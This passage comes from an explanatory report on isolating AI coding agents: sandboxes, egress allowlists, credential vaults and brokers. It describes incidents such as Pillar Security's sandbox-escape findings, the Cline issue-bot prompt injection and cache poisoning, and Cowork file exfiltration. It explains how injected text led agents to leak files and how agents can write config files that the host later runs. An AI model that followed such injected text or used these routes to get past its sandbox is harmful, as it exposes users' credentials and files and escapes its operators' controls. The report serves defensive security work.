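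4. If the container dies, the harness reports a tool error to Claude, which can ask for a new one.

The log is stored outside both the harness and the container, so a replacement harness can resume where the previous one stopped.

Anthropic keeps credentials away from the code Claude runs in two ways, one of which is for Git. When the service sets up the sandbox, it uses a repository's access token to copy the repository, then adds the token to the local Git remote, the setting that tells Git where to send and fetch changes. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how this setup keeps the agent from reading the token. Git normally stores a remote's address in a file inside the repository, so the agent could read the token there if it were simply part of the address.

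For other services, the credentials stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service. Neither the harness nor the sandbox receives the credential.

Moving the harness also made the service faster. Anthropic found that the median delay between a session accepting work and producing its first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, a measure of the slowest sessions, fell by over 90%. In the old design, every session waited for a container to start and copy the repository, even if it never ran any code. The improvement comes from starting containers only on demand, so a session that needs one immediately still has to wait. Even so, the result is evidence that stronger separation need not slow an agent down.

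*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review of the beta, judged the core controls solid and especially praised the vault. It also found gaps that the split does not address. Sandboxes had nearly unrestricted network access by default, so code could send out a customer's files even though it could not read the customer's tokens. Anyone with API access to a workspace could also attach a colleague's stored credentials to their own session and act with the colleague's permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy even if the sandbox doesn't fail. The review recommended keeping ordinary users out of the administration console and giving them an interface that handles only their own credentials.

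### OpenAI's guidance and GitHub's workflows

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* is for developers who use the company's Agents API and provide the environment where the agent's code runs. It recommends running the code on isolated computing resources, such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. It also recommends limiting outgoing traffic to approved endpoints. This limit does not cover connections to remote MCP servers, because they start from OpenAI's service, not the developer's environment.

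The environment has to contain one credential, a key that a program called the executor uses to connect the environment to OpenAI's service. OpenAI states that the agent's code can read this key. To limit the risk, the key can only connect environments, and the application's main key stays outside. OpenAI thus relies on narrow scope for protection, which Anthropic chose not to do. This is easier to defend for a key with one function than for a repository token with many, although the owner still has to revoke the key if it leaks.

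OpenAI recommends a credential broker for third-party services. It notes that a secrets manager, which stores secrets securely, does not help if the developer then copies the secret into the agent's environment.

GitHub starts from a harder position, because its agents run on CI runners. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, everything in a GitHub Actions job normally belongs to one trust domain, meaning that every process can reach the same secrets and the same network. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the company's system for running agents in such jobs, divides the runner's virtual machine into several containers:

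- The agent's container holds the harness and the commands it runs, but no model key or GitHub token.
- A firewall container passes the agent's web traffic through a list of allowed domains.
- An API proxy holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model provider.
- A gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers and starts each server in its own container.

Managed Agents separates the harness from the commands, whereas GitHub runs both in the same container and keeps the model key outside it. GitHub's design can run existing programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot with little change. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that the API proxy does not distinguish the harness from other code in the container. A hostile command cannot read the model key, but it may be able to send its own requests to the model at the repository owner's expense.

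Coding agents also need the compilers and other programs installed on the runner, which a bare container would lack. GitHub said in March 2026 that it mounts the runner's whole file system read-only and covers selected paths with empty directories. A secret in any other path would remain readable. The documentation now describes a mode that mounts only some system directories read-only, but gives the agent write access to the home and temporary directories.

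GitHub also restricts what an agent can write, because an agent without credentials can still flood a project with unwanted comments or propose hostile code. The agent can read the repository but not change it. A component called Safe Outputs saves the agent's requests to post comments or open pull requests. After the agent has finished, automatic checks remove secrets and unapproved links and enforce limits, such as three pull requests per run. A second AI agent then looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If everything passes, separate jobs carry out the requests, each with only the write permission it needs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is still a working draft, dated 1 October.

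In the issue-sorting example, the API proxy would hold the model key, and no container would need the package-publishing token. The agent could read the report and search the code, and a later job with permission to manage issues would apply the label. Hostile text in a report could still lead to the wrong label, but the agent could not directly change the code or release a package.

GitHub says its design trusts the hardware, the kernel, the container runtime and its own privileged containers. A flaw in any of them could defeat the other protections. The design also does not try to stop attacks through covert channels, the third class in Lampson's list.

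### IsolateGPT and the cost of separation

Isolation can also separate parts of the model's own work. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants that use third-party apps, such as an email app and a cloud drive. These assistants normally load every app's description and data into one conversation, where text from one app can influence how the model uses another.

IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process, with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request and picks the app. If one app needs another, it sends the hub a message in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user for permission before passing it on. Ordinary code carries the messages, so there is no language model at that step for injected text to manipulate.

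The researchers compared the isolated system with a version that had the same features but no isolation, using GPT-4 for both. They ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take over other apps or steal data. About 20% succeeded without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning. The researchers treat this as protection because the attack fails if the user refuses. This protection depends heavily on the user, and Anthropic's later experience with approval prompts in Claude Code suggests caution about relying on users to refuse.

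Isolation left the rate of correct results on app tasks unchanged, but it took longer:

| Type of request | Without isolation | With IsolateGPT | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Several apps exchanging data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

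The added time was under 30% of the original duration for about three-quarters of the requests. It was 1.24 times the original duration at the 90th percentile and 1.80 times at the 95th. A sample of requests cost 1.85 times as much to run. The test granted permissions automatically, so the figures exclude the time a user would spend deciding whether to grant them.

Nearly all of the extra time for requests with several apps went on planning and retrieving stored information, because each app's model had to work out its own part of the task. The process boundary itself added little time. The absolute times were measured with GPT-4 and are out of date, but the pattern probably still applies. Moving commands to another container, as in Managed Agents, doesn't multiply the model's work the way giving every component its own model does.

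IsolateGPT also does not stop attacks within a single app. Instructions in a hostile email can still make the email app do anything it is allowed to do.

### Egress allowlists

Most of these designs depend on an egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may contact. In Claude Code's version, which is typical, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network, so its traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against the list, which starts empty, and the user or a policy determines whether to allow hosts that are not on it.

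By default, this proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check which host a command asks for but not what the command sends. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can therefore let code send data out. It also warns that sandboxed code may be able to reach unlisted hosts, because the proxy must rely on the host name that the code supplies.

An agent can leak data through an approved destination, as outside researchers showed with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Cowork needed Anthropic's own API to work, so that address was approved. The researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. It concluded that approving a domain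 means granting every function the domain offers. Guan's team had likewise sent stolen credentials out through GitHub itself.

In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Sandboxed code could send data to an unapproved server through an approved one, so the sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that Vercel had told AIR it needed time to develop a patch.

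Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a simpler gap in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS had advertised the "Sandbox" network mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as complete isolation, but in March the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the mode did not fully block outbound communication. AWS later took further steps, and BeyondTrust confirmed in April that this outbound route no longer worked.

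An allowlist is still worth using despite these failures because it blocks the simplest leak, a direct connection to an attacker's server. It protects much better when each entry is narrow and the proxy also checks whose account a request uses, as the repaired Cowork proxy does.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic designed Cowork for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so it chose a stronger boundary than Claude Code's. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, including the harness. This improved security because no program outside the machine could grant the agent an exception, but when the machine failed to start, the whole application stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, much as it had done with Managed Agents. It also moved local MCP servers onto the host. Anthropic believes moving the harness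 had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic said that the virtual machine could access only the user's selected folder and a settings folder on the host. In July, the security company Accomplish AI reported that local sessions on a Mac had a writable connection to the host's whole file system. Only the administrator account inside the virtual machine was supposed to be able to use this connection. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the agent bypass that restriction and read and write files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

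The May and July accounts conflict, and it is unclear whether a change in the product between them explains why. Either way, the attack did not require a flaw in the hypervisor. The virtual machine was a strong boundary, but it contained a large shared folder that only a permission check inside the guest protected.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* notes that Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. A later version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, where it can't reach the user's disk, but people who choose to run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the configuration themselves. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that around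 500,000 users were exposed before Anthropic addressed the issue. The claim that Anthropic addressed it is more accurate for users who moved to the cloud version than for those who did not.

Another company, Armadin, reported earlier the same month that an attacker could gain full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and remove its network restrictions. The attacker would already need to be running code on the host, so Anthropic does not regard this as a security issue, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic's position is reasonable if the boundary exists only to protect the host from the agent.

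The virtual machine also limits companies' security monitoring. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it cannot detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. GitHub's design addresses the same problem by recording traffic at the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway, where everything entering or leaving the agent's container has to pass.

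### Credentials from the metadata service

A sandbox can contain valuable credentials even if code cannot escape it, because the cloud provider may supply them inside it. Cloud providers commonly run a metadata service, which programs on a virtual machine can contact at a fixed internal address to get facts about the machine. If the owner has assigned the machine a role, meaning a set of permissions in the owner's cloud account, the service also issues temporary credentials for that role, so developers don't have to store a long-lived key on the machine.

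In September 2025, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reported that AgentCore's code interpreters could obtain their role's credentials in this way, even in the restricted network mode. The interpreters ran in Firecracker microVMs, one of the stronger forms of isolation. Later research by BeyondTrust found the same arrangement in the other AgentCore environments, including those that run customers' agents and web browsers. Any code running in one of these microVMs can read its role's credentials.

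In these cases, the microVM kept the code from reaching the host or another customer's machine. But the code obtained credentials that are valid for anything the role permits, which can include access to stored data outside the sandbox. This is an almost pure case of ambient authority, because the code receives the role's permissions by virtue of where it runs. Scrubbing the environment would not help, because the credentials are not there until a program asks for them.

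AWS has since moved new agents to a version of the service that requires a session token. This protects against an outsider who can only trick a program into fetching an address. But the agent's code can still use the role, because any program on the machine can request a token.

Blocking the metadata service's address is a more direct remedy where the task does not need the role. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused to connect to an approved host name that resolves only to the metadata service or another local address, but a numeric address that the user has approved can still get through. On a hosted service, the customer may not be able to block the address and has to limit the role instead. An interpreter that only does calculations can run with a role that has no permissions, which makes its credentials useless to anyone who obtains them.

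## What passes between the agent and the host through shared files and caches?

A coding agent's job is to write files for others to use, so it can influence the host without escaping its sandbox, reading a credential, or opening a network connection. A developer who asks for a bug fix wants it in the project folder, where the editor displays it, the compiler builds it, and Git records it. Most sandboxes therefore let the agent write to that folder and protect the rest of the disk.

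This rule is less safe than it seems, because many files in a project folder control what other programs do. Git's settings can name helper programs for Git to start, and an editor's task file lists commands for the editor to run. A Python virtual environment, a project's own copy of the Python interpreter and its libraries, contains programs that tools elsewhere on the machine will start. If the agent writes one of these files, a program outside the sandbox may later read or run it with the user's full permissions, even though no process has left the sandbox.

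A shared project folder and Codex's shell snapshots are both storage channels in Lampson's sense. The folder can carry instructions as well as data, and a program that acts on those instructions becomes a confused deputy.

A stronger boundary doesn't help by itself, because a virtual machine that shares the project folder with the host lets the same files through.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

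*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 20 July 2026) describes seven ways to cross the sandbox boundary in four coding tools: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; OpenAI's Codex; Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI; and Google's code editor, Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel are researchers at Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on developers' machines.

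| Product | What the agent could write or reach | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Hook configuration | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Git folder under another name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The interpreter in a virtual environment | The editor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex | Git settings | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
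| Antigravity | An editor task file | The editor's task runner | Severity lowered, no fix listed |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker's local service | Docker Desktop | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a flaw in the default sandbox |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS that the sandbox left open | The operating system's program launcher | Severity lowered, no fix listed |

The first five findings depend on files. In the Docker case, the agent could ask a background service with broad access to the user's files to do what the sandbox forbade. The last finding came from a sandbox that allowed everything except a list of exclusions, a design that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults rules out.

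Cohen and colleagues argue that developers have long let project configuration files start programs because people wrote the files and other people reviewed them. An agent can now write the same files in the middle of a task, and the host's programs don't distinguish its changes from the developer's. The researchers conclude that an agent's reach "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

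The hook finding shows how hard it is to list all of those files. Cursor accepted a settings file from the project folder whose name marks it as Claude Code's. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor could run the commands in that file without dedicated approval from the user. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, notes that tools adopt each other's file conventions for convenience. The number of files that can start a program therefore grows, and no single vendor tracks them all.

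Cursor had a similar problem with Git. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that in versions before 2.5, an agent could write to poorly protected Git settings, which Git would then act on outside the sandbox. Pillar later found that Cursor's path-based rules protected the standard Git folder but missed a Git folder with a different name. The Python finding needed a separate fix, which arrived in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail*.

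OpenAI let Codex run several Git commands without approval because they normally only display information. The flaw was that Codex checked the commands' names but not their arguments, some of which can write files or start other programs. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now examines the arguments and asks for approval if the command can do more than read. OpenAI paid a bounty for the flaw as a high-severity bug.

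A separate Codex flaw needed no action by the agent. Codex ran Git outside the command sandbox to collect information about a repository, and Git applied the repository's own settings. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592*, an entry on the Croatian national computer emergency team's site, says that code from a hostile repository could therefore run with the user's privileges. An ordinary Git clone doesn't copy those settings, so the victim would have to receive the repository in some other form. The harness was the trusted program outside the sandbox here, as it was when Claude Code's Read tool opened a file for the model.

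### Different answers to the same report

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes sending nearly the same Docker finding to the teams behind Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI and getting a different answer from each.

A flaw in Cursor gave the agent read and write access to the user's home directory when Docker Desktop and a related development tool were installed, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), which rates its severity 7.7 out of 10. Cursor agreed that the agent should not reach Docker from inside the sandbox and fixed the problem.

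OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE, arguing that the exposure depends on configuration. In Codex's current permission model, commands cannot contact local services like Docker's unless the active profile explicitly allows it. This argument is reasonable for the current default, because a user who allows Docker by name has made a deliberate choice, but weaker for the configuration Lisichkin tested, in which the user had turned on network access, perhaps just to download packages.

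The Gemini CLI team said the finding was not a bug because its documentation already described the risk. Of the three replies, this comes closest to saying that the attack is outside the product's threat model. It is also the least convincing, because a warning protects only the users who read it and change their set-up.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing injected text. That is true, but developers open unfamiliar repositories every day, and coding agents are sandboxed largely for that situation. In December 2026, Miner found that Pillar's posts still listed no fix for either problem and advised schools to check Google's current status before approving Antigravity for students. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI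 coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, but Pillar's table lists fixes from only two, Cursor and OpenAI.

Pillar's tests show what the boundaries allowed, but they don't measure how often injected text would persuade a model to exploit it. Lisichkin acknowledges that his demonstrations give the agent explicit instructions because that is easiest to reproduce. Pillar also sells a product for this problem, but the vendors' fixes and the CVE entries support most of its findings, so the commercial interest matters more for its recommendations than for its facts.

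### What Claude Code protects in a shared folder

Claude Code makes certain files unwritable even inside the folders that its sandbox opens to shell commands. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. The protected paths fall into four groups:

- Claude Code's settings, hooks, skills, custom commands and MCP configuration, both in the project folder and in the folders above it.
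- Shell startup files, Git's hooks and settings, and the configuration folders of the VS Code and JetBrains editors, in the project folder.
- Files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal storage.
- Most of Claude Code's own folder in the user's home directory, along with its stored login credentials.

The list covers the kinds of file in Pillar's hook and task findings. It also covers files that don't exist yet. On Linux, the sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder at such a file's path while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code can't save settings at that path until the user deletes the placeholder.

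A user can turn off the sandbox's file restrictions only as a whole, not for a single protected path. The network restrictions stay in place. Anthropic warns that commands could then alter startup files or Claude Code's settings and give themselves wider access the next time they run. Project settings cannot turn off the file restrictions, so a downloaded repository can't disable its own containment. When the subprocess scrub is on, Claude Code ignores any setting that turns off the file restrictions.

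Sandboxed commands use a temporary directory that belongs to the user, while unsandboxed commands normally use whichever one the user's shell specifies. A program outside the sandbox that looks for a file in its usual temporary directory will therefore not pick up one that the agent left in the sandbox's directory. Anthropic presents this separation mainly as a way to make tools work inside the sandbox. Users can easily get around it by putting temporary files in the project folder, which Anthropic's documentation recommends when both kinds of command need them.

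When several agents work on one repository, each can have a worktree, a separate folder with its own copy of the project's files, but all the worktrees share the main repository's Git folder. An agent must write to that folder to record a commit, so Claude Code lets an agent in a linked worktree write there but keeps the hooks and settings inside it read-only. The agent can still change the repository's record of branches, which the other worktrees also use.

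Anthropic's documentation describes several gaps. The protected list applies only to shell commands, and Claude's file-editing tools have a different one. Users can also name commands that always run outside the sandbox. If one of those commands runs a script or acts on a file in the project folder, Claude can write that file and then have the command use it with the user's full access. Making more folders writable carries a similar risk if they contain programs or startup files that something else will run.

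A sandbox needs a separate restriction on access to local services, as the Docker finding showed. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command contact Docker's service effectively gives the command access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code can block these connections only if the user has installed an optional filter.

Protecting files also interferes with ordinary work. Git commands that merge changes or switch branches fail when they need to replace a protected file, for instance because a colleague has updated the project's Claude Code skills. The user can approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the command in another terminal. Both options let the protected file change, so the safeguard then depends on the user knowing what the new version contains.

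A list of protected files can't include the project's source code, tests and build scripts, because the developer uses the agent to change them. The developer will eventually run these files, often outside the sandbox. At that point, the remaining protection is whatever review the developer gives the changes, or a second sandbox around the program.

### The build cache at Cline

Shared storage in a CI system may be less visible than a project folder. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. This closely resembled the hypothetical issue-sorting job.

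This design improved on the hypothetical one by limiting what the job could access. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code. It held no token for publishing Cline. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the problem, found that the only secret directly exposed to the agent was an Anthropic API key (*Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, 2026).

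But the issue agent's job shared a build cache with the job that published nightly test versions of Cline. On GitHub, any workflow on a repository's default branch could use that branch's cache, even if its configuration never mentioned caching. The nightly job loaded software libraries from the cache and had access to Cline's publishing tokens. An outsider who steered the issue agent could therefore alter those libraries and run their own code with access to the tokens.

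Keeping the publishing token out of the issue job therefore did not protect it, because the attacker could use the cache to send code to the job that held it. Scrubbing would not have helped either, since the cache carried program files, not environment variables. The design went against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, because two jobs with very different levels of trust depended on the same storage.

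The separation between nightly and production releases also failed, for a similar reason. The nightly job had its own tokens, and the production release job did not use the cache. However, two of the marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to a single extension, so the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The nightly npm token could do the same because Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

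Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, and Claude followed the injected text in every attempt. His efforts to get the real project fixed took much longer:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the vulnerability privately to Cline |
| 8 January to 7 February | He tries three more times to reach the company |
| 9 February | He publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes |
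| 10 February | An anonymous person tells him that they hold working publishing credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all the publishing tokens and found no unauthorised releases |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program without permission |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version, 2.4.0 |

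The unauthorised release was possible because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none, but that page did not display the exposed token.

Version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program, on the computers of people who installed or updated Cline's command-line program during those eight hours. Nothing else of substance in the package had changed, and the editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity, a CI security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's security advisory, listed in a public database as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating is fair for what users received but doesn't reflect the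 access involved, since whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

How the attacker obtained the token is not certain. Khan noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had already tampered with the cache. He considered the issue agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes this route as reported, not established. The unauthorised release and the exposed token are certain, and Cline accepts that its issue job was vulnerable in the way Khan described.

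Cline removed the issue jobs, stopped using caches in jobs that handle release credentials, and eventually revoked the right token. Its npm release job now proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who or what is making a request, so it doesn't need a long-lived token that somebody could steal and use days later. The job still has to avoid caches, because hostile code from a cache could run while the job has permission to publish.

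### Fresh machines, read-only mounts and separate caches

Running each task on a fresh machine keeps the agent's files away from programs on the developer's laptop, such as editor extensions that might scan them. It also puts the laptop's Docker service out of the agent's reach. When the task ends, the operator can discard everything except the result, so that files the agent left behind cannot affect the next task.

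The drawback is that the remote machine starts without the project or its libraries and has to copy or install them each time. Developers also can't watch the agent's edits appear in their own editor unless they connect it to the remote machine, which opens a new channel between the two.

The agent's work still has to get back to the host, and the transfer can itself break the isolation. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's command for copying files out of a container. A hostile container could make the command create or overwrite files outside the folder the user had chosen. Docker confirmed that the flaw also affected copies from Docker Sandboxes. Returning the work as a pull request lets the developer read it first, but the review has to include configuration files and scripts that people often skip.

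A build cache exists to carry files from one machine to the next, so fresh machines would not have solved Cline's problem. GitHub's hosted runners already start each job on a new virtual machine.

Read-only mounts suit an agent that only needs to read. The issue-sorting agent could search a read-only copy of the project and keep its notes in a temporary folder that the host never uses. For a coding agent, only part of the project, such as Git's settings, can be read-only, and the agent will run into the same failed merges as Claude Code's users. The harness also has to apply the restriction correctly. According to the security company Aikido, Codex versions up to 0.80.0 did not make sensitive folders such as Git's read-only before turning on a Linux sandbox, so an agent could write to them. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.81.0.

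Khan advises against loading anything from a cache in jobs that have production publishing credentials. The release job then installs its libraries afresh, which he estimates adds a few minutes to a build. That is a small delay for a job that runs once a night. Giving the release job's cache entries different names would provide weaker separation, because other workflows on the same branch could also write entries under those names.

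Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate package name and publisher account, with tokens that cannot access the production package. The maintainers would have to run two sets of accounts, and people who test nightly versions would have to install a different package. But an attacker who took over the nightly job could then reach only those testers, not users of the production version.

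## Can an agent use a credential that it never holds?

Cline's release job no longer stores a publishing token, because npm accepts another proof of the job's identity. Most services an agent calls still require a key or token with each request, and scrubbing can't protect a credential that a command needs.

A credential broker adds the credential to a request after the request has left the sandbox. The agent can use the credential but cannot read it, so injected text cannot make the agent print it in a log or post it in a comment. However, the broker has to send each credential only to its intended destinations, and the agent can still use the credential to make harmful requests. Capability tokens address the harmful requests by limiting what a credential can do, whoever holds it.

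### From placeholder to real credential

Managed Agents' vault and GitHub's API proxy both work as brokers. The usual sequence is:

1. The operator stores the real credential with the broker, outside the sandbox, and names the destinations that may receive it.
2. The sandboxed code gets a placeholder credential, a worthless string in the variable or file where it expects the real one.
3. The code makes an ordinary request, with the placeholder where the credential belongs.
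4. The broker compares the request's destination with the approved list.
5. If the destination is on the list, the broker puts in the real credential and forwards the request.
6. The service's response returns to the sandbox through the broker.

The placeholder mainly keeps existing programs working. Some agents won't start unless a variable such as OPENAI_API_KEY has a value, and some check that the value has the right format, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. A placeholder that ends up in a log or a public repository does no harm, because the service doesn't recognise it.

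Several vendors now offer brokers for agents. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes one that runs outside the sandbox and adds authentication headers, the parts of a web request that carry a key or token. Brokers differ in how they carry out step 5. For the services it supports by default, Docker's broker overwrites the authentication header regardless of what the sandboxed code put there. Claude Code's broker looks for the placeholder and replaces it.

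### Claude Code's mask setting

Claude Code users can list credential files and environment variables that sandboxed commands should not read, and choose one of two modes for each. "Deny" blocks the file or removes the variable. "Mask" shows the command a placeholder that Claude Code generates anew each session, and the sandbox's network proxy acts as the broker.

Each masked credential can have its own list, called injectHosts, of hosts that may receive it. These hosts must also be on the sandbox's general network allowlist. If the user leaves injectHosts out, the proxy supplies the credential to every host on the general allowlist.

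Anthropic's documentation gives an example with two tokens. GH_TOKEN, for GitHub, has api.github.com as its only listed host, and NPM_TOKEN, for the npm registry, has no list of its own. If the general allowlist contains api.github.com and registry.npmjs.org, the proxy treats requests as follows:

| Placeholder in the request | Destination | What the destination receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GH_TOKEN | api.github.com | The real GitHub token |
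| GH_TOKEN | registry.npmjs.org | The placeholder |
| NPM_TOKEN | registry.npmjs.org | The real npm token |
| NPM_TOKEN | api.github.com | The real npm token |

The last row is probably not what the user intended, since GitHub's API has no use for an npm token. The default is convenient, but a user who adds a host to the general allowlist for some other reason also makes it a destination for NPM_TOKEN. Docker had a similarly permissive rule for what it calls custom secrets, but tightened it on 3 November. Since version 0.51.0, its proxy no longer fills in a custom secret that has no destination hosts (Docker, 2026). This default is safer because if a user forgets to list the hosts, the request fails instead of sending the secret too widely.

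#### Decrypting the traffic

Nearly all requests that carry credentials use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't replace a placeholder inside it.

The broker therefore has to terminate TLS, which means ending the encrypted connection at the proxy and opening a second one to the real service. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for another broker, describes a proxy that presents the sandboxed program with a short-lived certificate from the sandbox's own certificate authority. If the program trusts that authority, it accepts the certificate, and the proxy can then read and change the request.

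In Claude Code, this feature is experimental and off by default. If a user masks a credential without turning it on, the service receives the placeholder and authentication fails, without exposing the credential. Even with the feature on, the proxy doesn't inspect what commands send, so data can still leak to an approved host.

Some programs don't work with this arrangement. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line program and several others may reject certificates when they run inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they have the user's full access and stored credentials, so masking no longer protects anything from them. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings and can't connect from inside the sandbox. If the password in DATABASE_URL is masked, a program can still read the rest of the address but usually can't connect to the database.

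#### Signing AWS requests again

Requests to AWS never contain the secret key, so the proxy has no secret to replace. The program uses its secret key to compute a signature over the contents of the request. It sends the signature with an access key ID, which AWS uses to find the right key and check the signature.

A sandboxed program that has only placeholders for its AWS credentials computes a signature that AWS would reject. Claude Code's proxy recognises the placeholder for the access key ID and signs the request again with the real key. This works only if the user masks both the ID and the secret. If the user masks only the secret, the proxy doesn't re-sign the request, and AWS rejects it.

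The proxy can't recompute the signatures on some AWS requests, including streaming uploads and presigned URLs (links with a signature built in). It blocks these requests by default. Claude Code can instead forward some of them, but AWS still rejects them, so the only benefit is that the program gets AWS's own error message.

#### When a pattern finds nothing to mask

Credentials are often stored in files with other settings that a program needs. On Linux, Claude Code can give commands a copy of the file with only the secret replaced by a placeholder. The user supplies a search pattern that identifies the secret. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks the whole file, so programs that authenticate with it don't work in the sandbox.

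On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the entry and lets commands read the original file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent, such as a token in a settings file before the user has logged in. But a pattern also matches nothing if it contains a mistake, or if a program's developers change the format of its settings file. In those cases, commands can read the secret.

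The name filters used for scrubbing have a similar weakness, because they also give access to whatever they fail to recognise. Anthropic advises using "deny" when the pattern might miss a secret. Claude Code automatically denies access if a masked file is larger than 8 MiB or isn't ordinary text, or if the entry names a whole directory.

#### Who may authorise masking

Claude Code accepts "deny" entries from settings stored in a project's repository. A deny entry can only remove access, so an attacker who controls the repository gains nothing by adding one. A denial in any settings file overrides a mask for the same variable.

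A "mask" entry, however, makes the proxy send a real credential to a host. An attacker who could add one to a repository could name their own server as the host. Claude Code therefore ignores "mask" entries in a repository's settings and accepts them only from the user's own settings, the administrator's settings or a command-line option. It applies the same rule to the settings for TLS termination, AWS signing and adding credentials to unencrypted requests.

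Both modes apply only to sandboxed shell commands, so a user who masks a credential file needs a separate rule to keep Claude's Read tool from opening the original.

### OpenAI's guidance

Claude Code comes with a broker, but OpenAI tells developers who use its Agents API to supply their own. OpenAI's guidance describes the same arrangement, in which third-party credentials stay outside the agent's environment and an external proxy adds them to requests for approved destinations. The guidance doesn't specify how the proxy should find a placeholder, handle TLS or sign AWS requests.

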